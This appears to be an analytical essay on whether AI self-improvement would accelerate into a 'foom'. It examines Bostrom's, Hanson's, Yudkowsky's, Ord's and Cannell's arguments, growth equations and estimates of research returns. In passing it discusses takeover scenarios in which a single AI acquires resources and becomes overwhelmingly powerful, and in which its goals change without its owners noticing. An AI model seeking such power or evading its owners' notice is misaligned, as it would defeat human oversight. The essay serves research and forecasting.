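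*Superintelligence 6*, a guide for an online reading group, turns Bostrom's chapter into ten numbered steps. In slightly shortened form, they are:

1. Growth in intelligence equals optimisation power divided by recalcitrance.
2. Recalcitrance will probably fall or hold steady when AI reaches human level.
3. People will then put more optimisation power into AI research.
4. The ratio will stay high for a while before the crossover, the point after which the AI's own work drives most of its improvement.
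5. Either a high ratio before the crossover will produce explosive growth, or the crossover is close.
6. So human-level AI will reach the crossover within minutes to years.
7. After the crossover, optimisation power will climb ever faster as the AI becomes more capable.
8. Recalcitrance will not grow much between the crossover and superintelligence.
9. So AI will go from the crossover to superintelligence within minutes to years.
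10. So human-level AI will probably become superintelligent within minutes to years.

The guide describes this argument as unconvincing and its fifth step as the most controversial. Suppose, for example, that Google makes searching the internet 10 per cent faster. If its staff spend 0.5 per cent of their working time on searches, they save 0.05 per cent of their time, and the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. Feedback this weak would take a very long time to matter. Google would have to supply nearly everything its employees rely on before a 10 per cent improvement in its products made those employees about 10 per cent more productive.

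The third step also has a gap, because more effort doesn't always bring faster progress. Public funding for renewable energy rose steeply around 1980, but the guide finds surprisingly little trace of this in measures of technical progress. That is only one quick example, but Bostrom's argument depends on extra effort having a large effect.

Bostrom suggested that a human-level AI could quickly become much better by reading the whole internet. A commenter on the guide questioned whether such easy gains would remain at human level, asking why the AI wouldn't have read most of the internet on the way there. The objection has held up well, since developers trained language models on huge amounts of internet text long before the models could do a researcher's job.

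Someone could accept all ten steps and still reject most of foom. The conclusion allows for a rise that takes several years, so it doesn't establish the speed claim, and it doesn't cover resources or factories. It depends on locality, but the ten steps include no argument for it. The crossover is the point at which *one system* produces most of what it needs to improve. If a thousand systems in fifty companies improved one another, AI as a whole could drive its own progress without any single system reaching the crossover.

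### What Sotala found in the 2008 debate

According to Sotala's 2013 summary, Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, that its impact would be almost unprecedented, and that some people should work on making it friendly. They disagreed about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from "nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful". Hanson put it below 1 per cent and Yudkowsky above 10 per cent.

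Those figures are closer together than the tone of the debate suggests. Each is an estimate of the chance that the AI is hand-coded, the change is sudden, and a single system ends up with the power. Hanson could have raised his estimate of a sudden change a great deal and still kept the combined figure under 1 per cent.

Sotala divides Yudkowsky's case for rapid improvement into three quantities. *Optimisation resources* are inputs such as computing power, *optimisation efficiency* is how well the system uses them, and *optimisation slope* is how many good improvements are easy to reach. The first two together resemble Bostrom's optimisation power, and a steep slope resembles low recalcitrance. Yudkowsky adds that an AI can work on its own efficiency, which creates a feedback loop.

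Yudkowsky thought a self-improving system should "either flatline or blow up". His example of flatlining was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Doug Lenat that could modify its own rules of thumb, including the rules for modifying rules. After a while it stopped finding useful changes. He argued that gradual progress at a pace people could follow would require exactly the right law of diminishing returns.

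Hanson objected mainly to the later steps. He imagined twenty deep insights, each of which doubles a system's effectiveness and so lets it find the next. That would make the system about a million times as effective, but Hanson said it still wouldn't be enough for one AI to take over the world. By his count, humanity as a whole was about ten orders of magnitude bigger than one person, and the AI would start well below one person. So acceleration could be real and resource acquisition could still fail.

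Hanson suspected that the disagreement over locality was about whether architecture or content matters more to intelligence. If intelligence depends mostly on a few powerful ideas about the design of minds, one team might find them and get far ahead of everyone else. If it depends mostly on a vast stock of knowledge and small skills, a community that shares improvements should outpace any team working alone. So two people can agree about how fast AI will improve but disagree about foom because they disagree about what intelligence consists of.

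### Long chains and many routes

Once the package is split into claims, a reader might give each one a probability and multiply. Critics of foom have long made similar arguments. In an essay quoted in *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), Hanson puts the scenario's probability at much less than 1 per cent because it "stacks up too many unlikely assumptions". He writes that few technologies advance in large jumps, few improve abilities across the board, and few powerful ones stay secret inside one project. A technology with all three properties must be rarer still.

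Hanson's chain also requires that the AI become an agent with goals of its own, that its goals change radically as it grows, and that its owners fail to notice. These assumptions concern whether foom ends in disaster, and Yudkowsky's definition doesn't include them. Hanson's figure therefore covers more than the five claims and isn't an estimate of the probability of a fast, local rise alone.

One reader replied that big lumps and broad improvement are correlated, since the ability to self-improve would bring fast progress. Speed and secrecy are also correlated, because it is much easier to keep a secret for three weeks than for three years. If one claim makes another more likely, multiplying their separate probabilities underestimates the chance that both are true.

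Yudkowsky had answered the general argument in December 2008, in "Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc." He borrowed a point from the psychologist Robyn Dawes about lawyers, who seldom tell a jury that the defendant killed for money *or* jealousy *or* revenge. A list of alternatives sounds weak and undecided, but it is more probable than any single story on it. Yudkowsky then gave three arguments short enough for a T-shirt, and said that a hard takeoff could happen even if only one of them was true:

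- Computing power doubles every eighteen months, so what happens when computers do the research?
- People have brains much like those of chimpanzees and are far more powerful, so the upward slope must be steep.
- Human brains are only four times the size of chimpanzee brains, so imagine an AI that suddenly gets a thousand times as much power.

These are different arguments for a fast rise, so refuting the first doesn't refute the other two. All three support only the claims about acceleration or speed, not those about locality or factories. They would all become less convincing if making a mind smarter became sharply harder just above human level, so together they provide less support than three independent arguments would.

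The same post argues that a foom will probably take less than a week or more than a century, because the range in between is narrow on a scale that runs from the shortest physical times to the age of the universe. Yudkowsky admitted that this was "a pretty naive version". The argument fails if AI progress depends on things that happen on a human timescale, such as months-long training runs.

*Multiple Stage Fallacy* presents Yudkowsky's later and more general case against multiplying stages. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump at most a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican nomination, because he thought Trump had to pass six stages with no better than even odds at each. By late March Trump had passed four. Even odds on the last two would have left him a 25 per cent chance, but prediction markets put it at 75 per cent. Silver had presumably judged the late stages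 by the world he expected, rather than one where Trump had already passed the early ones.

Two other mistakes push such estimates down. Forecasters treat a stage as necessary when there is a way around it, and they avoid probabilities near 0 or 1, so listing enough stages can make almost anything look unlikely. The probability that several things all happen is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. This formula works if every stage is necessary and each probability is estimated assuming the earlier stages have happened, so Yudkowsky goes too far when he recommends avoiding the method altogether.

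Lists of routes can mislead in the other direction. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that a forecaster who slightly overestimates the probability of each of many routes and adds them up can make almost anything look likely. The post adds that people rarely do the sum and just say that the case is disjunctive, which leaves the overestimate implicit.

The right method depends on the prediction. The critics are right about the full 2008 package, because each extra requirement can only lower its probability, and a fast rise shared by ten companies would not count as a local foom. Yudkowsky's approach is right for any single claim that several routes could make true, and for broader outcomes such as people losing control of AI, which might also follow from a slow or shared rise. A common mistake is to show that the full package is improbable and then conclude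 that nothing drastic will happen.

People also disagree about who has the burden of proof. In an exchange under *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, one participant saw no reason to be more than 90 per cent sure that AI progress would stay at a survivable pace. Another replied that mere possibility could not justify "piling on several a priori unlikely assumptions". Each asks the other side to justify its probability, and splitting up the claims at least shows which probabilities they need to argue for.

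### Who accepts which claims

In the matrix below, "open" means that the person's argument, as described so far, doesn't settle the claim. Cotra's two rows are views she describes, and she doesn't say there which one she holds. The economist Bryan Caplan doubts that superintelligence is plausible, but writes on Econlib (2013) that if it came, it would come gradually and in a decentralised way. Christiano predicts a slow takeoff but still considers an intelligence explosion "very likely", according to AISafety.info. Only Yudkowsky in 2008 accepts the whole package, but people who agree on little else accept the build-out claim.

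| | Acceleration | Speed: weeks or less | Locality | Resource acquisition | Physical build-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | Yes | Likely, but two years would do | Yes | Yes | Yes, probably with nanotechnology |
| Hanson | One jump to much faster growth | No | No | Not by a single system | Yes, across the economy |
| Caplan, on Econlib | Doubtful | No | No | No | Open |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Yes | Possible, in a range from minutes to years | Likely unless projects collaborate | Likely for a lone leader | Open |
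| Christiano | Yes | No | Mostly no | Open | Yes, with world output doubling in four years and then in one |
| Naam | Some speed-up, but no runaway | No | Open | Open | Open |
| Cotra's fast view | Yes | Months for the software | Open | Open | Yes, within months, weeks or days of the software explosion |
| Cotra's slow view | Yes, once AI automates chipmaking too | No | Open | Open | Yes, within years |
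| Binder | Set aside | Set aside | Open | Possible for a country with a head start | Yes, even without other new technology |

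## Check whether self-improvement would speed up or fade

AI can keep improving itself without speeding up. Whether it speeds up depends on how much research ability each improvement adds, compared with how much harder the next one is to find. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) introduces this problem using the example of the world's first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942.

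The pile's behaviour depended on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produced by splitting uranium atoms. The reaction dies away if *k* is below 1 and grows exponentially if it is above 1. Fermi raised *k* in small steps by having a neutron-absorbing rod pulled out. After each step the number of neutrons rose and then steadied, until *k* reached 1.0006 and the number kept rising. It doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later.

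The growth was this slow only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons are released late, as fission products decay. Without these delayed neutrons, *k* would have been slightly below 1. If the prompt neutrons alone had given a *k* of 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. So with the same multiplication per round, growth can be a thousand times as fast if the rounds are shorter.

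In one of Yudkowsky's scenarios, an "intelligence fizzle", *k* is below 1. Most interesting problems need exponentially more computing power for each further step in performance, so an AI that invests work *w* in itself gets back only about log(*w*). If *w* is 1,000, the gain (with logarithms to base 10) is 3. Reinvesting that gain raises it to 3.001, and further rounds add almost nothing. In this scenario, a million copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would get little more done than one.

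In an "intelligence combustion", *k* is barely above 1. The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades, even though it is full of clever people who reinvest what they discover. On this view, switching from brains to chips wouldn't change that. AI would gradually take over more of the work, and growth would gradually speed up. Yudkowsky attributed the view to Hanson, who hadn't confirmed it.

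An "intelligence explosion" needs a *k* well above 1. Yudkowsky's evidence for such a *k* was human evolution, which did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He also relied on his 2008 point that an AI, unlike people, could redesign itself. It could do that, or buy more servers, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. Yudkowsky called the evolutionary comparison "incredibly oversimplified", and natural selection is a poor guide to how hard it is to write better software. He wanted each side to write down its curve of returns so that people could check the curves against history and rule some out.

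### Deriving the condition

Economists already had a suitable equation. Charles Jones published it in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies, and recent work on AI applies it to software:

d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *L*<sup>*λ*</sup> × *A*<sup>1 − *β*</sup>

*A* is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work a given set of chips can do with it. The left-hand side is how fast *A* rises. *L* is the amount of research labour, and *δ* only sets the scale.

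The exponent *λ* (lambda) allows for researchers who duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way. If *λ* is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent *β* (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *β* is 0.4, each doubling of *A* cuts the percentage growth rate that the same researchers achieve by about 24 per cent.

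Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate:

growth rate of *A* = *δ* × *L*<sup>*λ*</sup> × *A*<sup>−*β*</sup>

With a fixed number of researchers, this rate falls as *A* rises, so progress is slower than exponential. Jones suggested that technology had still grown exponentially because it allowed the population, and with it the number of researchers, to grow exponentially too.

Now suppose that AI does all the research. The amount of labour is then the amount of compute, *C*, multiplied by the efficiency with which the software uses it, so *L* = *C* × *A*. Putting this into the growth rate gives

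growth rate of *A* = *δ* × *C*<sup>*λ*</sup> × *A*<sup>*λ* − *β*</sup>

If *C* stays fixed, only the last factor changes. Better software supplies more researchers, which raises the growth rate, but it also uses up the easier ideas, which lowers the rate. Growth speeds up if *λ* is greater than *β*, is exponential if they are equal, and keeps slowing without ever stopping if *λ* is smaller. Each doubling takes 2<sup>*β* − *λ*</sup> times as long as the one before. The computer scientists Ray Solomonoff (in 1985) and Hans Moravec (from 1999) had already applied the same reasoning to AI that speeds up chip improvement.

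Most people sum up the comparison in a number called *r*, but they don't all define it the same way. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use *r* for the ratio *λ*/*β*. If research effort has been growing steadily, this is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative effort doubles. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord uses *r* for 1 + *λ* − *β*, the exponent of *A* in the equation for d*A*/d*t* after the substitution. Both versions are above 1 exactly when *λ* is greater than *β*, so both give the same answer on whether progress accelerates. But their values usually differ, so a value of one can't go into a formula meant for the other. From here on, *r* means the ratio.

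### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. If *λ* is 0.6 and *β* is 0.4, the ratio is 1.5 (Ord's exponent would be 1.2), and each doubling of software efficiency takes 2<sup>−0.2</sup>, or about 0.87, times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 6 months, infinitely many doublings would take 6/(1 − 2<sup>−0.2</sup>) months in total, or about 46 months.

If ideas get harder more quickly and *β* is 0.75, the ratio is 0.8 and Ord's exponent is 0.85. Each doubling takes 1.11 times as long as the last. The table shows how long each case takes to reach the same levels.

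| Software efficiency, compared with the start | *β* = 0.4 | *β* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6 months | 6 months |
| 32 times | 23 months | 37 months |
| About 1,000 times | 35 months | 8 years |
| About 1 million times | 43 months | 32 years |

Even in the accelerating case, progress speeds up slowly at first. After two years, software is improving only about twice as fast as at the start. Its efficiency doubles 24 times, to about 17 million times the starting level, before any doubling takes less than a week. So self-improvement can accelerate without producing the rise within weeks that foom claims, especially if something stops the process before the last few months of the series of doublings.

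The ratio alone doesn't determine the timing either. If *λ* is 0.3 and *β* is 0.2, *r* is still 1.5, but each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last and the series ends after about 90 months, nearly twice as late. Estimating a date therefore requires the separate values of *λ* and *β* and the length of the first doubling.

Another problem is that *A* measures software efficiency, which lets a company run more copies of an AI but doesn't make each copy cleverer. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion", and thinks it is something of a lower bound because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. Ho and Whitfill, of the research group Epoch AI, point out in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) that an infinite number of copies of GPT-2 would arguably have little effect on the world.

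Chan and colleagues get the same condition for AI that becomes more capable, but only by assuming that a given gain in capability has the same effect as a proportional increase in the number of researchers. This assumption is too cautious if a genius can do what no number of mediocre researchers can. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models both kinds of improvement and also finds a threshold at 1, although its version of *r* depends partly on how fast AI takes over tasks that still require people.

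### Estimates of *r*

Ho and Whitfill estimated *r* from how fast AI software had improved and how fast research effort had grown. They took existing estimates of software progress in computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models. A language model in 2025, for example, might need about a third of the training compute that an equally good one needed in 2024. They counted the papers published in each field as a stand-in for the number of researchers. If research effort doubles and software efficiency quadruples, *r* is 2.

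Chan and colleagues' central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. All are above the threshold, but they are very uncertain. The 90 per cent credible interval for language models runs from 1.07 to 3.21, meaning that, given the data and the model, there is a 90 per cent chance that the true value lies in this range. In the other two fields the intervals run from 0.73 to 2.09 and from 0.38 to 2.71, so progress there could easily fade.

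Ho and Whitfill also tried a different measure of research effort for language models, using OpenAI's compute spending and staff numbers from 2022 to 2025. Each year, compute spending grew about 3.7-fold, staff about 2.3-fold and software efficiency threefold. With compute weighted at two thirds and staff at one third, *r* is about 0.96, slightly below the threshold. Two reasonable measures of research effort in the same field therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether progress would accelerate.

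Neither count is very good. Counting papers on language models leaves out ideas from other areas, such as residual connections, which let signals skip layers of a network and came largely from computer vision. OpenAI's figures leave out the academic research that its staff read. Academic effort has probably grown more slowly than effort inside the companies, so including it would lower the growth rate of total effort and raise *r*. Ho and Whitfill also had to assume that software improved at a constant rate, although reasoning models may have sped up the improvement.

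Other errors probably make the estimates too high. The data come from years when compute was growing very fast, and some software improvements pay off only with a lot of compute. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, helps large training runs much more than small ones. Chan and colleagues conclude that *r* would be lower than the historical estimates if the stock of chips stayed fixed, which is the premise of a software-driven intelligence explosion. When Ho and Whitfill account for scarce compute in one simple way, all their estimates fall below 1.

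On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run and better tools for models, and counting these might raise *r*. The estimates also measure training efficiency, but the size of an automated workforce depends on how efficiently developers can run models. Nobody knows whether the returns are similar for both.

The best estimates therefore slightly favour acceleration after full automation, but they don't account for bottlenecks and can't rule out a fade. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar condition for acceleration that also covers partial automation, and its rough calculation puts current returns below the threshold.

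### From *r* to a date

Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's results to calculate how quickly progress would accelerate. They average the estimates from the three fields, which gives a *λ* of 1.40 and a *β* of 1.01. Each doubling then takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements take to double training efficiency. After eight or nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today.

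This calculation measures time from the point when AI does all AI research. It also assumes that *r* stays constant and that nothing else slows progress, as Chan and colleagues make clear.

The value of *λ* is a more serious weakness. In Jones's equation *λ* is normally at most 1, because doubling the number of researchers should at best double the pace. A value of 1.40 means twice as many researchers working at the same time make progress about 2.6 times as fast. Ho and Whitfill call exponents above 1 unrealistic and hope the ratio is more reliable than the two numbers behind it, but the timing depends on the difference between those numbers.

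If *λ* is 1 and *β* is lowered to keep the same ratio, reaching a tenfold pace takes about 23 months. If *λ* is 0.6, it takes about 37 months. The software also has to improve much more before progress reaches that pace, nearly 4,000-fold with a *λ* of 1, compared with about 360-fold in the original calculation. The figure of 1.5 years is therefore one point in a range that reaches three years or more, even if *r* is right and there are no bottlenecks.

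The equation may not hold at such speeds. Economists have tested it on economies where inputs and productivity grow by a few per cent a year. It also contains no limit on how much research people or machines can do at once, so, taken literally, it implies that enough researchers could make unlimited progress in five minutes. In reality they would have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

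Ho and Whitfill think that further statistical analysis of the existing data would add little and that experiments would be more informative. A laboratory could give randomly chosen researchers different compute budgets and measure how much each group improves the software. It could also test whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones, or find out how much past progress came from better data rather than better algorithms. The role of data matters because a shortage of good data could stop a self-improvement loop that looks self-sustaining in theory. Tests at the largest scale would cost as much as training a leading model, so only a few companies could run them.

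### How long each round takes

In the accelerating example, software efficiency goes to infinity by month 46. Ord doubts anybody in the field believes this would literally happen. He shows that the vertical asymptote comes from two assumptions, and that without them growth can stay faster than exponential forever and still be finite at every point in time.

One assumption is that the speed of progress depends on a fixed power of *A*, in which case any power above 1 leads to an asymptote. But d*A*/d*t* might instead equal *A* × log(*A*), for example if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the number of researchers grew. Progress would then outrun every exponential, because the exponent itself would grow exponentially, but *A* would still be finite on every date. Ord tests for an asymptote by adding up the time needed for each small gain in *A*, all the way to infinity. For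 *A* × log(*A*), the total time is infinite, so there is no asymptote.

Few formulas behave like this, but the exception matters because AI developers improve their systems in rounds, not continuously. Ord compares this to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the noise rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, because the sound has to cross the gap each time. In AI, a round can take seconds if it only changes the tools around a model, months if it changes the main training run, and decades if it requires a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips.

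A finite number of rounds, each with a finite gain, cannot produce an infinite result. An asymptote therefore requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time, so the generation time has to shrink quickly towards zero. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, shrink too slowly. If the rounds do shrink fast enough, the gains can get smaller from round to round and still produce an asymptote, provided that their sum has no limit.

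Two of Ord's examples show that growth without an asymptote can reach enormous values much sooner than growth with one. In the first, round *n* takes 1/*n* of a unit of time and multiplies *A* by 2<sup>*A*</sup>. In the second, round *n* takes 1/*n*<sup>1.01</sup> and only adds 1/*n* to *A*. Only the second has an asymptote, at about 100 units of time. If *A* starts at 1 in the first example, it exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe after four rounds, or about two units of time. Someone who worries about foom should worry much more about the first example. A proof that a true singularity is impossible would therefore be of little help in judging whether AI could leave people behind in a few weeks.

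Ord thinks it very unlikely that rounds of self-improvement can become arbitrarily short. Some rounds last only seconds, but an AI that keeps redesigning the tools around an unchanged model would probably soon run out of improvements. Eth and Davidson considered an AI that speeds up its own training, so that each generation arrives sooner than the last, but they didn't suggest that this could continue forever.

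If rounds can't get shorter than some minimum and each one improves AI by a fixed proportion, which Ord finds quite plausible, an explosion might go through several stages. At first people do the research, and progress is exponential at human speed. As AI takes over, rounds get shorter and the growth rate climbs. This is the only stage where growth is faster than exponential. Once rounds are near their minimum length, progress becomes exponential again, at the much higher speed of machines. Finally, it levels off as the AI approaches some limit.

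A minimum generation time changes the worked example a lot. Suppose each round doubles software efficiency and takes at least 3 months. The doublings stop getting shorter after month 23. By month 46, when the original curve becomes vertical, efficiency is nearly 7,000 times its starting level. That is still a huge gain, but the doublings come at least 3 months apart, so people could watch them happen.

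In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026), of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, reaches a similar conclusion in a different way. Burtsev defines a reproduction number for AI progress, much like Fermi's *k*, that compares how much an improvement boosts later research with how quickly research gets harder. When the number is above 1, small gains grow from one development cycle to the next, but the length of the cycle limits how fast they grow. If the number is 2 and a cycle takes six months, a small gain can at best double every six months, however much effort a company adds.

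In Burtsev's model, fast progress doesn't prove that the self-improvement loop is self-sustaining. More money and chips can make progress fast while the reproduction number is below 1, and a loop that has just passed 1 may at first look like ordinary progress. Several laboratories could also pass the threshold together when none would alone, if each builds on the others' improvements.

Ord is just as cautious about measurements. If some measure of AI ability grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after, and the pattern continued, growth would be faster than exponential but have no asymptote. Returns measured over a limited period are some evidence about later returns, but further gains could become easier or harder. He suggests that governments require leading laboratories to report their generation times, particularly for the main training run and the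 reinforcement learning that follows it. These times would be much easier to check than *r*.

Progress doesn't have to keep accelerating to be dangerous. If automation made AI research ten times as fast and the pace then stayed constant, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human rate. Ord thinks this could bring many of the same dangers as an explosion.

### How much room is left

Even a loop with a high *r* and short rounds must eventually stop. Chan and colleagues accept that *r* must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical limits, but they don't know how far away those limits are. Ord adds that an explosion could end long before AI reaches the limits of intelligence. Silicon chips and neural networks may be far worse than the best possible hardware and software, and some skills may require training data that nobody has.

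In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023), Jacob Cannell argues that self-improvement has a low limit because the human brain is already close to the best that anyone can build without giving up something else, such as speed or size. Yudkowsky had written that the brain's computation was about half a million times less efficient than the laws of thermodynamics allow, and that its software was less than 1 per cent efficient.

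On energy, Cannell replies that if the brain performs about 10<sup>14</sup> synaptic operations a second on 10 watts, a millionfold improvement in efficiency would leave about one electronvolt for each operation. He considers this too little for reliable conventional computing, which erases information as it runs and must use a minimum amount of energy for every bit it erases. Reversible computers could avoid that minimum in theory, but he expects them to be enormous, fragile or very limited in what they can compute. This is a fair objection to a millionfold gain in energy efficiency, but it has little bearing on a sudden rise on existing chips, which would have to come mostly from software, as Cannell himself says.

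His argument about software is less exact. Evolution has tried designs for brains over hundreds of millions of years and has found similar solutions in distant branches of the animal kingdom. Researchers have rediscovered those solutions as neural networks, so he thinks it unlikely that a design thousands of times better remains to be found. He adds that game programmers have usually needed only a few years to get nearly all the performance out of a new console, and that no engineer is likely to get a modern game engine running on an Atari 2600.

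Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample was AlphaZero, which surpassed all human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. Cannell replies that it used thousands of specialised chips and played far more games than any person could in a lifetime, so it learned less from each game than people do. He also thinks Go is so simple that most of a large brain is wasted on it. A reader pointed out that AI has also beaten people at Dota 2, a much more complicated video game, and asked how complicated a task must be before the brain's advantage appears.

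Another reader objected that Einstein did far more for science than an average person with a brain of about the same size. If so, software might go further still. Cannell answered that fame exaggerates the differences between scientists, and that of the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived, none seems to have been ten times as able as von Neumann. He may be right about people, but the best human scientist isn't necessarily close to the best possible one, because evolution had to build brains that could be born, fed and cooled, and were good at much besides science.

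The comparison with chimpanzees is harder for Cannell to explain. If animal brains are also near the limit of efficiency, people shouldn't have been able to surpass other animals by so much. He argues that language let people pass on what they learned, a change that can happen only once. That may also be right, but AI systems can copy everything one of them has learned to all the others, which people have never been able to do. Cannell expects such differences to transform the world, but without a foom.

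Software has improved a great deal since Cannell wrote. If training efficiency really has doubled every 4.5 months since spring 2023, it has risen several hundredfold, so the software of 2023 was nowhere near its limit. This is compatible with Cannell's argument. He allowed for gains of "a few" orders of magnitude and thought developers would need most of them just to reach powerful general AI. He ruled out a sudden leap, and these gains came gradually, while compute was also growing.

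One of Cannell's critics guessed that software alone could bring a further 10-fold to 1,000-fold gain before AI had to wait for new hardware, probably around 100-fold in 6 to 12 months. Cannell found much of the mechanism plausible. The guess rests on no data, but it gives a range to compare with the calculations above. Chan and colleagues' tenfold pace requires about a 360-fold gain, which is within that range, but the version with *λ* set to 1 requires nearly 4,000-fold, which exceeds it. In the worked example, a ceiling at 1,000-fold would stop the process after about 35 months. Software would then be improving four times as fast as at the start, with each doubling still taking about six weeks.

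## Check how close measured automation comes to that point

The estimates of *r* apply when AI already does all AI research and only diminishing returns slow progress. Companies haven't reached full automation, and other things could slow the research even if they had.

A shortage of labour probably wouldn't be one of them. Chan and colleagues start from the roughly 10<sup>13</sup> tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) that OpenAI's chips can generate each day. On one set of AI research problems, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. If a researcher's daily work takes that many tokens, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, assuming that expert-level AI needs no more computing power than today's models. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction, but even the low end, 2 million, is far more than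 the thousands of researchers that the leading companies now employ.

### Compute, data and the other bottlenecks

Millions of automated researchers would have to share the same chips for their experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that experiments took about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and final training runs 10 per cent. If the stock of chips stays fixed, extra researchers help only to the extent that more thinking can substitute for more experiments.

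In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used changes in the relative prices of researchers and compute to estimate how easily AI companies can replace one with the other. If useful experiments can stay small while the largest training runs grow, they estimate that companies can do this fairly easily, so more researchers can make up for missing compute. But if experiments have to grow in proportion to those runs, they estimate that companies can't do it at all. Chan and colleagues report that, in this case, the limited data imply that a software-driven intelligence explosion is impossible.

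Better algorithms don't remove this obstacle by themselves. Suppose a company has enough chips to run 100 experiments, each a tenth the size of its main training run. If its algorithms become ten times as efficient, each experiment achieves ten times as much, but so does the main run. An experiment at a tenth of the new scale needs as many chips as before, so the company can still run only 100.

Nobody knows which case is right. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at the frontier. But developers already predict some results of large runs from very small ones, and a huge automated workforce might improve those predictions.

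Like the transformer, some other software improvements help mainly at large scale. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained old model designs with and without particular innovations, and accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. All but about 2.6-fold of it came from changes whose benefit depends on scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which capability equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is software efficiency and *T* is training compute. If *T* is 100, raising *A* from 10 to 100 makes the system ten times as capable, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing.

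This counts against an explosion on a fixed stock of chips, though perhaps less strongly than it seems to. Companies may have found methods that suit large training runs because they were planning large training runs. If they could no longer add chips, they would presumably look for other methods.

Data could run short too. By one forecast, the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even today's rate of progress after 2028. People may also struggle to demonstrate tasks that are beyond them. In mathematics and coding, developers get around these limits by letting a model attempt problems and training it on whether the attempts succeed. This method suits AI research fairly well, because an AI agent can change a training program, run it and see whether the result improved. In biology, checking an attempt often requires slow, expensive laboratory work.

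So AI might keep getting better at AI research while improving more slowly at most other things. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "narrow" acceleration and consider it more likely in the near term than a broad one. A narrow acceleration would count as recursive self-improvement, but an AI that was brilliant only at software and mathematics would hardly be far smarter than everything else in Yudkowsky's sense.

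Tasks that AI can't do are another obstacle. Suppose training a model involves two processes, each using one unit of compute, and AI cuts the compute needed for the second by a factor of a thousand. The total falls from 2 units to 1.001, slightly less than a halving, and further work on the second process can save at most another 0.001. Other improvements have limited room. A program that already gets half of a chip's maximum performance can be made at most twice as fast on that chip. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up whatever it is good at and progress then slows until it learns to do the rest.

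A mathematical model by Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin and colleagues gives some reason to think that such tasks need not prevent an explosion if automation advances quickly enough. The model covers research on both software and hardware, so it is indirect evidence about software alone. Chan and colleagues point out that no data show which tasks will stay difficult to automate, or how much they would matter.

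Finally, some steps take a long time no matter how many researchers a company has. The largest training runs can last three months or more. But a company can keep improving a model after its main run, and more efficient training could shorten the run. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how much time these methods could save.

### Why efficiency and capability both matter

Karthik Tadepalli, of the research institute GovAI, studied partial automation in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Many mediocre researchers may not be able to replace a brilliant one, so Tadepalli tracks two quantities instead of counting researchers. *Capability* is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, and *efficiency* is the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of compute.

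Suppose AI can do half of all research tasks, and its efficiency on them rises without limit. People still have to do the other half. In Tadepalli's model, total research can then never exceed

*L* / (1 − *α*)<sup>1/(1 − *σ*)</sup>

where *L* is the number of human researchers and *α* is the share of tasks AI can do. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how well extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. Tadepalli sets it at 0.61, which means not very well. With half the tasks automated, the ceiling is about six times what the people could achieve alone. With 90 per cent automated, it is about 370 times.

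If AI learns to do more tasks but never gets more efficient, the company has to spread the same chips over more tasks, so each task gets less computing power. Total research can't exceed the work of the human researchers plus what the chips can supply, however many tasks AI can do.

Progress can keep accelerating only if both limits rise fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Tadepalli therefore calculates *r* separately for efficiency (*efficiency returns*) and for the human ceiling in the formula (*capability returns*). An explosion requires both values to be above 1.

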